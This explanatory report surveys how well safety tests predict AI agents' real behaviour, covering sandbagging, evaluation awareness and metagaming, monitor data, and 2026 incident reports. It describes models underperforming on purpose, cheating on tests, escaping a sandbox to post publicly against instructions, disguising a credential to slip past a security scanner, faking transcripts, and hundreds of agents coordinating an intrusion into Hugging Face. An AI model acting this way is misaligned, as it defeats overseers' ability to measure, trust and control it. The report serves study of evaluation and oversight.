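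In the second phase, the blue team had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct example from a test restored its full performance on that test, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The other sandbagger, Oak, hid its ability only on hacking exercises. The team ran out of time before it could train Oak on those, and judged two of the five models correctly. Analysis after the game showed that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points.

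The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the example probably taught Oak something as well as unlocking what it could already do. Honest models sometimes improved too, one by 10 points on hard science questions. Fine-tuning is therefore an unreliable way to catch sandbaggers. This matters less for a threshold decision, because the developer needs to know what the model could do when others use it and doesn't have to determine whether it was holding back.

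The training example has to come from the dangerous task itself. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not with Oak. Training the models to stop refusing didn't help with either. The blue team took its examples from Claude, which was stronger than the models under test. A developer testing the strongest model in the world has no stronger model to take examples from, so a person has to complete the task first. That is manageable for a science question but very expensive for an attack that takes an expert weeks.

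Only two sandbaggers took part in the final game, both built from the same base model, so the results can't be used to estimate a detection rate. The game may also have made detection harder than it would be in practice, because the red team trained the underperformance in directly, whereas a model that decides to sandbag may have to reason about it in writing that people can read. But Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

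### Other ways to detect sandbagging

Detection works much better when nobody has tried to prevent it. In the auditing game's practice round, which used simpler models, the blue team found one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and accused no honest model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs in concealment.

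Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Noise normally lowers a model's performance, but sandbagging models improved, presumably because it disrupted whatever was suppressing their performance. Taylor and colleagues tried a related method after their game, but it took a lot of effort and still raised false alarms.

Psychologists use multiple-choice tests to check whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score at about chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this method to small language models instructed to do badly. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, which makes the test ineffective. Soopal and colleagues warn more generally that a detector that catches one fixed sandbagging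 model may fail once somebody adapts the model to evade it.

Training might remove sandbagging even if testers can't detect it. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), by Emil Ryd and colleagues at MATS, a research training programme, found that training could largely undo sandbagging even with a weaker model as the supervisor, but only if the sandbagging model couldn't tell training from real use. If it could, it did well during training and went back to sandbagging afterwards. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* points out that the tasks were short and single-step. An agent working for hours has many more chances to make a mistake that looks honest.

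### With and without instructions to sandbag

Van der Weij's group, and later UK AISI in its own tests, found that models can sandbag when told to, at least sometimes. The danger here is that someone who wants a model to score below a threshold could train it to fail, and an outside evaluator without permission to fine-tune the model would probably not notice.

Less evidence exists about models that sandbag without instructions, and much of it comes from situations that gave the model a reason to. In a test by OpenAI and Apollo, o3 wrote that good results in physics would bring a penalty and that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another case it considered underperforming and then answered honestly. *Propensities Please* (2026) used a similar incentive with Kimi K2.6, which the researchers had first fine-tuned. They told the model that it had already got ten questions right,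 and that developers would remove some of its abilities if it got more right. The researchers present the result as evidence that the model has a propensity to sandbag, and don't claim to have caught it sandbagging on a real test.

A capability threshold creates such an incentive. A model that has information about its developer's policy can predict that a high score may delay its release or lead to more restrictions. These experiments don't settle whether that prospect would influence its behavior.

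Anthropic says in its 2026 Risk Report that a model could reduce its performance on dangerous-capability tests because people instruct it to or because it chooses to, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A misaligned model might do so to improve its chances of release or to be monitored less. Kumari writes that Anthropic can't rule out this risk, but she mentions no confirmed case.

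Anthropic also looks for sandbagging in its test records. *Sandbagging*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts for signs such as refusal and deliberate inaccuracy. For the biological tasks, Anthropic used a version of the model trained only to be helpful, which avoids most refusals. Grading transcripts is a reasonable way to catch a model that sandbags clumsily or writes down its plan, but the auditing game gives little reason to expect it to catch a model like Cedar.

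Eliciting a model's full ability remains a problem even without sandbagging. In its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), Anthropic said it lacked "high confidence in our elicitation" in its tests of Claude Opus 4's ability to commit sabotage.

### How large the margin has to be

The gains from larger budgets translate very roughly into longer time horizons. Suppose a model succeeds on half of the tasks of some length, and ten times as many tokens raise its success rate by 11.7 percentage points, as on FrontierMath. Its odds of success then rise from 1 to about 1.6. In a fit to Claude Opus 4.5's results on METR's tasks, the log-odds of success fall by 0.41 each time task length doubles. At that rate, the gain is equivalent to a time horizon about 2.2 times as long. If a better scaffold also doubles the horizon, the developer needs a safety margin of a factor of about 4.5 for elicitation alone.

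If the danger level is 16 hours and the developer allows for six months of progress, that margin lowers the alarm threshold to about 1.3 hours. GPT-5's time horizon was already above that in August 2025. Because the slope comes from software tasks and the gain from mathematics, this threshold could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Even so, a developer that took these results seriously could hardly have used METR's time horizon to rule out such a danger in any leading model since then.

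A fixed margin can't make up for a bad test. Applying the same conversion to GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% gives a horizon more than 600 times as long, which is implausible as a forecast and much larger than any buffer a developer would accept. A margin can't cover sandbagging either, because a model that controls its score can deliberately stay below any threshold. The developer needs to either get separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging or fine-tune it on the dangerous task and use the higher score.

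Checking whether the score is still rising when the budget runs out is more useful than a fixed margin. McFadyen and colleagues treat growth of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens as weak. If the score is rising faster than that, the test gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. A flat curve is better evidence, but the scaffold may be what is limiting the score. A flat curve can also mislead when testers count only complete successes. A tester who recorded only whether a model finished The Last Ones would have seen a flat line at zero up to 30 million tokens. AISI counted how many of the 32 steps each model completed, which can show progress long before the first success.

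A rule-out can also stop being valid while the model stays the same, because users will build better scaffolds than the testers had. Cheaper tokens have a similar effect, since a tenfold drop in price would let an amateur afford a run that only a well-funded group could have paid for during the test. A developer can't take back weights it has published, so its original test of such a model has to allow for every scaffold that people will build while the model is still in use.

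## Comparisons of behaviour in tests and in real use

The most direct way to check a behavioural test is to compare its results with records of what the same model does for its users. Usually only the developer has those records, so much of the research has instead studied whether models can recognise that they are being tested. A model that can't recognise a test can't behave better because of it, though it may still meet different tasks in real use.

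### Telling a test from real use

Needham and colleagues (2025), from MATS and Apollo Research, measured this ability, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Half the transcripts came from tests and half from real use, and the researchers asked models and people to tell which was which. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes the transcripts as ranging from basic chats to complex work with tools.

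Given a random pair of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the people in the comparison reached 92%. The model and the people both did better on transcripts of agents than on chats. Models could also often identify a test's purpose. However, the models were asked to make these judgements, and an agent working on a task might never consider whether it is being tested.

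An agent that can tell tests from real use with only moderate accuracy can still distort test results if it acts on its guesses. Suppose an agent guesses correctly in 80% of sessions in both settings, and misbehaves in 10% of the sessions it believes are real use and in none of those it believes are tests. It will misbehave in 2% of test sessions, because it mistakes a fifth of them for real use, and in 8% of real sessions. The test therefore underestimates the rate of misbehaviour in real use by a factor of four.

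How well models can tell tests from real use also depends on how the test looks. For its simulated AI company, AISI built software that produced records closely resembling real coding sessions. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI did little better than chance at telling these records from AISI's own use of Claude Code. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied open-weight models in scenarios like the blackmail one and found that their awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was. Adding realistic details, such as convincing email addresses, may therefore help little if no company would make the request.

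The four models in AISI's comparison date from 2025, and later models seem better at telling tests from real use. OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

### Metagaming

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, define *metagaming* as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's story. The term comes from tabletop games, where it describes players using knowledge from outside the game. Metagaming is broader than recognising a test, because an agent can think about who might be checking its work without deciding whether it is in a test. For example, an agent that obeys an instruction only because a hidden monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, whether it is in a test or in real use.

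Schoen, of Apollo, and Nitishinskaya, of OpenAI, followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. This stage was meant to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no alignment scenarios. In capability tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, since metagaming also grew in a scenario where the model's reasoning stayed about the same length. The researchers suspect that thinking about how a task is graded helps a model score well on many kinds of task, in which case developers will keep producing metagaming by accident.

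The habit was sensitive to incentives. When the researchers told the model in one scenario that scoring above a certain level would block its release, signs of awareness increased over the course of training. The signs did not increase when the researchers reversed the rule, so that a score below that level would block release. Awareness measured in one scenario may therefore be a poor guide to awareness in another, particularly if a high score has consequences for the model in only one of them.

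Later alignment training had mixed effects. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a scenario that gave the model a reason to sandbag, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether metagaming fell in the falsified-logs scenario because the model had stopped thinking about oversight or because it had only stopped writing about it.

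Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. When OpenAI searched a sample of its staff's recent conversations with Codex, its coding agent, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of them. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, they confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns. These two rates can't be compared because the models differ, and a search of written reasoning misses any metagaming the model doesn't write down. Still, both rates are more than a thousand times lower than the rate in the coding scenario. A test that triggers metagaming in half its runs therefore measures how the model behaves in a state that is rare in ordinary use.

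### Changing what the model recognises

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it wrote that the scenario was real, but that correlation doesn't establish a cause. Experiments that directly change whether a model recognises a test provide stronger evidence.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers that it suspected a test, or refused to go on, in about 13% of tests. Anthropic researchers found that the model's internal representations of ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training. When they suppressed these representations, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*.

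Even so, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition accounted for only part of its improvement over them. Anthropic suspects a fairly innocent cause, that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles. Users don't give the model that reminder, though, so the test still makes its behaviour look better than it would be in real use. Some of the extra misbehaviour in the experiment could also have come from general carelessness, which might result from making a model less able to notice fake or suspicious content.

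Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, similarly reports that removing evaluation awareness led to more covert harmful behaviour and adding it led to less.

In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested whether adding one sentence to the prompt changed how often a model cheated. Given a task with a tempting way to cheat, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", it cheated in 7%. The same sentence made almost no difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment for this comparison, and peralice describes it as very tentative.

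Fable 5.2 cheated when peralice tested it on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws. It had looked almost perfectly honest in most of peralice's other environments, all of which were built to catch cheating. An agent that has learned to recognise such traps would behave this way, and a developer who tested only with traps would conclude that it had nearly stopped cheating.

Anthropic measures how often a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its choices in the company's own audits. An automated investigator examines each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32%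 for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because readers need to know whether the choices got better or worse before they can adjust the overall result.

Kumari reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that if models often know they are being audited and can hide their aims when they know it, auditors should not expect to catch a misaligned model. It suggests measuring how well a model can evade an audit, and using the result to decide how much weight to give a clean audit. This would at least replace a vague worry with a capability test, though a model could fail that test on purpose.

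### OpenAI's comparison with real use

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) directly compared models' behaviour in tests and in real use at OpenAI. They found that models behaved worse in tests, contrary to what the evidence above suggests. They studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. For each of six models, they compared the success rate in a safety test with the success rate in real-use decisions that depended on a comparable distinction.

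The Argentine news site Infobae reports that all six models did worse in a test on respecting warnings than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The real cases came from anonymised Codex records.

In 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, depending on the model, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were in an evaluation. They also wrote this in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases, far above the 0.01% that OpenAI found for metagaming in Codex conversations. However, the models and measurements differ, and the real cases in this study all contained some kind of warning, which may itself make an agent suspect a test.

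A model's success depended most on what it thought the test was for. It succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when it correctly inferred that the test was about heeding warnings, but in only 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting *prompt injection*. The success rate over all attempts was 46.1%.

Prompt injection means planting text in a web page or file to trick an agent into following a stranger's instructions, and developers train agents to ignore such text. A warning that an agent finds during a task can look much the same. For example, an agent about to delete some old files might find a note saying that another team still needs them. It stops if it takes the note for a genuine warning, but if it takes it for a planted trick, it may decide that it should carry on with the user's task. It then fails a test of whether it heeds warnings because it was trying to pass a test of whether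 it resists prompt injection.

Hsu and Arnesen tested this explanation by changing what they told the agent. Telling it only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success. Success rose substantially when they told it the correct purpose and fell substantially when they told it a wrong one. The models that most often wrote down a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between test and real use.

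The prompt that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour fits this to some extent, because it told the model that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which partly reveals the benchmark's purpose. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* provides further support. It studied how the open-weight model Qwen3-32B responded to requests in a safety dataset. The model's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries.

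The comparison with Codex is limited, according to the paper, because the test cases only approximately match the real ones and six models are too few for firm conclusions. The approximate matching matters because people who write tests tend to look for hard cases. If the warnings in the test were more ambiguous than those in everyday coding, the models would do worse on it even if they did not recognise it as a test.

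The experiment with stated purposes doesn't rule this out. It shows that an agent's view of the purpose affects its test score, but not how much of the gap between tests and real use comes from that. To find out, researchers could put the same warnings, word for word, into the test and into real sessions with volunteers. With only six models, the link between wrong guesses and large gaps could also be partly due to chance, or could reflect some other difference between older and newer models.

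The real cases also involve mostly everyday warnings, since those are what users' agents usually encounter. An agent could succeed in these cases by heeding nearly every warning and still ignore the rare one that matters most.

### A bias that can run either way

Recognising a test improved Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in some cases, but it seems to have made the behaviour of OpenAI's six models worse when they misjudged what the testers wanted. If tests always made models look better than they were, a developer could compensate by requiring a better score than it needed. The OpenAI result suggests that this correction would sometimes be in the wrong direction.

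The size of the correction is uncertain too. Suppose a developer requires that an agent heed warnings at least 80% of the time in real use, and a new model heeds them 60% of the time in the test. Its rate in real use would be about 70%, a fail, if its gap were the smallest of the six, and about 97%, a pass, if its gap were the largest. The developer can't tell how large the gap is until it has records of the new model in real use, which requires deploying the model, at least to its own staff.

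OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published a month after the comparison, accepts that the test can be biased in either direction but maintains that it is useful for ranking models. That is plausible when the differences between models are large, but gaps between test and real use that vary this much could reverse a close ranking. A model with 50% in the test and the largest gap would reach 87% in real use, while one with 65% and the smallest gap would reach 75%.

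A developer that sees a low score will usually try to raise it through training, and a model can score higher by getting better at guessing what the test is for. Going by the OpenAI figures, an agent that always guessed correctly might score 15 points above the average of 46.1% without being any more careful in real use. The developer could get a similar gain by making the test's purpose more obvious. A rising score is good evidence of progress only if behaviour in real use also improves.

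### Tests built from real conversations

One way to make tests more like real use is to take a real conversation, remove anything that identifies the user, and have the new model continue it. The tasks, untidy files and half-finished instructions are then real, and they appear in roughly the same proportions as in actual use. This partly solves the problem that test tasks differ from real ones, at least for the kinds of work people already give to the previous model.

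Replaying a real conversation as a test is fairly simple for a chat, because the model only has to write the next reply. An agent acts on its surroundings, and a test can't let it send a real email or delete a customer's files a second time, so software has to simulate what the tools would have returned. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that inconsistencies in these simulated results can reveal that the scenario is artificial, even when the conversation at the start was real. Longer tasks have more results to get right. An agent that checks a file's size, changes the file and checks again may notice if the new size doesn't match the change.

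More capable models are better at spotting such inconsistencies, as well as made-up data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. OpenAI says that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. This also makes comparisons over time less reliable, because a new model that does better than its predecessor on an unchanged test may be safer, or may have recognised that it was being tested.

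Outside testers also don't have the conversations from real use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, consider public collections of real chats as a substitute, since prompts written by testers can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy to recognise as tests. Such chats are less promising for testing agents, because they don't contain the files, tools and permissions that an agent works with.

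OpenAI now combines three sources of evidence: fixed tests, observation of models during training and in use, and auditing agents that use a lot of computing power to search for failures. The auditing agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a restricted environment to recover lost data, and fabricating records without telling the user. Because the auditor keeps changing the situation until something goes wrong, the number of failures it finds can't be used to estimate how often users will encounter them.

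The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists two remedies besides realism. Developers can limit what a model learns about evaluations during training, or suppress its awareness during the test, as Anthropic did. Keeping descriptions of tests out of the training data would not have prevented what happened with o3 if that model learned to think about graders from being graded. Suppression requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers have only if the developer grants it.

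### Whether ability carries over to real work

Awareness of being tested can also distort ability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, in some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test of its ability to find obscure information on the web and decrypted the answers. The score then counts this as research, although the model could not do the same for a user's question, which has no answer key. Like GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, the episode is also evidence of a different and more worrying ability.

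METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to study whether agents that do well in tests are as useful in real work. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools.

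The programmers expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed that it had saved them about 20% of their time. This is a reason to distrust surveys in which staff estimate how much AI speeds them up. Some AI developers use such surveys to judge how near their models are to a threshold for AI research.

The trial measured something quite different from a time horizon. The programmers knew their code very well, which left less for the AI to contribute, and the projects had high standards for style, documentation and testing. An agent that could do a task better than a newcomer might still slow down a programmer who knew the project well. The trial also used tools from early 2025, so the 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

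METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, shows that the figure is hard to update because programmers become less willing to work without AI as it becomes more useful. Programmers from the first trial now worked about 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. But many participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks where it helped most. Other programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI half the time. METR therefore thought the true gain was probably larger than its estimates, and began redesigning the experiment.

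Test scores can be a poor guide to usefulness partly because code that passes the tests may still need work. In 2025, METR gave 18 tasks from projects like those in the trial to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions METR examined was ready for the project to accept without changes. They lacked documentation, had too few tests of their own, or contained untidy code that would cause trouble later.

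For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), also from METR, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of software repair. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. This estimate adjusts for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human solutions that the projects had actually adopted. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, which could not revise their work after criticism, as a person would. They might have closed much of the gap if they had been able to do so, or if they had been given instructions about the project's standards.

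How much this gap matters for a safety threshold depends on the danger. Code that speeds up AI research has to fit into a large system that other people or agents will build on, so untidy work loses much of its value. Malicious code only has to work once, so it can do harm even if a maintainer would reject it for lacking documentation. A developer can reasonably discount a benchmark score when estimating how much a model will accelerate research, but should not apply the same discount to a score for breaking into computers.

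The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. It calls this general problem the *evaluation gap*. It adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

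The report came out nine months before the comparison at OpenAI and mainly covers dangers that tests miss. Tests can also exaggerate a danger. If a developer holds back a model for ignoring warnings in a test that it would have heeded in real use, the developer loses time and money, and its staff may take the next alarm less seriously. For now, developers can tell which error a particular test makes only by watching the model in use, beginning with their own staff.

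## Monitoring data and incident reports from 2026

Developers learn what agents do outside behavioural tests from monitors and incident reports. A *monitor* is software that checks agents' actions, before or after they happen, and flags or blocks suspicious ones. Its data show how often a behaviour occurs, but only if the monitor recognises that behaviour, and only where it is switched on. An incident report describes a single case, which proves that something can happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unnoticed.

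### Anthropic's figures for August

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that about 30,000 agents doing the company's own research and engineering were running at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that a monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

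That comes to at least 21,000 blocked decisions in the month, or nearly 700 a day. If 30,000 agents split a billion decisions evenly, each makes about 1,100 a day, so the monitor would block a continuously running agent about once every six weeks.

A second system reviews transcripts afterwards. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people, so people see about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. According to Business Today, the system flags one or two transcripts per 1,000, which implies that it reviews 50 to 100 million a week. If those came from the same agents as the billion decisions, each transcript would contain only two to five decisions, far too few for long tasks. The two systems probably cover different activity or count it differently,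 so their rates can't be combined.

Neither figure is a rate of misbehaviour, because the monitor may have blocked many harmless commands that looked dangerous and may have let harmful ones through. Suppose one in ten blocked decisions was harmful, or about 2,100 in the month. Anthropic would have published the same count whether the monitor caught 90% of harmful decisions and missed about 230, caught half and missed about 2,100, or caught a tenth and missed about 19,000.

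Anthropic could estimate the catch rate by having agents attempt harmful actions in a sealed-off copy of the platform and counting how many the monitor blocks. Reading a random sample of the decisions the monitor allowed would be much slower. If the monitor let through 2,100 harmful decisions in a billion, a reviewer would have to read nearly half a million to expect to find one.

The figures would be more useful for tracking change. If the block rate doubled after Anthropic introduced a new model, while the monitor and the work stayed the same, the company would have good reason to investigate. But the published rate covers all the agents together, so outsiders can't use it to check any particular model's tests.

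### How incidents become public

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of agents used inside four AI companies. Eighteen came from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The list leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look.

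In the version of the catalogue from before the July attack on Hugging Face, no agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. This is only somewhat reassuring, because an agent that did erase the evidence would probably not have made it into the catalogue. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed much more severe incidents or not reported them. The count also can't be turned into a rate, because METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only the ones that seemed most interesting in a quick review.

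Companies also decide what to disclose. Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders made them public.

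In September OpenAI adopted a policy of regular disclosure, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, and published six cases of model misalignment. One model uploaded a file of research data to the internet without permission so that it could cite it in its answer. Another left itself instructions to invent missing financial data and hide this from the user. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that an incident need not cause harm to qualify for disclosure under the new policy. OpenAI warned that the six cases were not a complete account and did not show how often such incidents happen. If the number of published incidents now rises, the new policy may be the reason.

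### The long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access, then paused that access because the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not captured.

In one internal evaluation, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task that is also a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the isolated computer it was working on, and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post but could not take back the leaked method, because other participants had already seen it. The method was harmless,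 and six later record-setting entries cite the post.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model disguised the credential it was using until the scanner no longer detected it. It wrote, in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step might have looked acceptable by itself, so any monitor that judges one action at a time could miss this kind of behaviour.

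Earlier models failed to find a weakness in the sandbox and gave up on posting to GitHub. If a developer had taken this as evidence that they respected the restriction, it would have been a mistake to expect the same of a more persistent successor. Results for the phone agents that avoided unsafe purchases only because they tapped in the wrong place were misleading in a similar way. Test length also matters, since a test that ended after half an hour would have missed the GitHub post. A longer test might have caught it, but only if its designers had thought to include the same conflicting instructions.

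OpenAI found these problems before releasing the model outside the company. Its gradual approach worked to that extent, because few people had access and OpenAI was watching them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack was much more serious. OpenAI was testing several models on the hacking exercises in ExploitGym when agents broke out of their sandboxes and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI never intended to release. To learn what the models could do, OpenAI had given them fewer safeguards in these tests than its products have.

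Signs of trouble appeared during training. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared system that supplied their software, and two weeks later an agent used the same system to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. In early July the agents overloaded the system and caused an outage. The people who handled the outage did not know about the messages, so they rebuilt the system and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

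METR and Redwood Research investigated separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, that about 1,200 of them used the message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. If there were at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% of them joined, but more than half of those that used the board did.

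One agent's discovery made an attack much more likely for hundreds of others, which violates the usual statistical assumption that agents choose independently. A tester who ran each agent alone could have measured a low attack rate and still been unable to predict what would happen when thousands of agents could exchange messages.

Most of the trouble started with exercises that the agents could not solve. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The agents most involved also used very large amounts of reasoning.

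The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the exercises, but they carried on because they had read that the scorer would also check how they obtained each answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. METR thinks agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer.

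Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that breaking into the company's servers was clearly unethical, and another posted its refusal on the board itself. Others had doubts but proceeded when a fellow agent told them to go ahead. A test that recorded only whether an agent objected at first would have counted these agents as safe.

### Whether earlier tests would have predicted the attack

Tests had given some warning before the attack. METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often, so a careful reader could have expected a similar model, stuck on an impossible exercise, to look for answers where it wasn't allowed to. In its study of the four companies, METR had also judged that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment.

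An attack by 700 cooperating agents was harder to predict. It surprised even a member of the investigating team, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows. METR's catalogue of earlier incidents would also have been little help in predicting how agents treated the evidence. In July, agents found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. More than 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained such fakes, though all were small and easy to notice. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that agents mostly wanted to deceive the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

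The most specific warning came from a training run that had contributed to the research model. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common as training went on. It reviewed the run only after the attack, with a monitor it had improved using what it knew by then. But the behaviour could have been detected weeks earlier, and the team that noticed some of it in May did so without a new monitor.

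The outside investigation also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards work, so claims about what they would have stopped depend on OpenAI's own account. Such investigations may also remain rare, because METR had about 35 employees and was struggling to hire more, according to Business Standard.

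### Whether a check at release comes too late

OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, so a threshold applied only at release would not have covered it. The public post in the long-horizon case also came out of an internal evaluation. All six cases OpenAI published in September happened during training or evaluation. Anthropic has also had incidents during its cybersecurity evaluations.

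Of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards. METR believes that most of the incidents from public documents happened in real use. Since a system card normally appears when a model is released, most of that use was probably internal.

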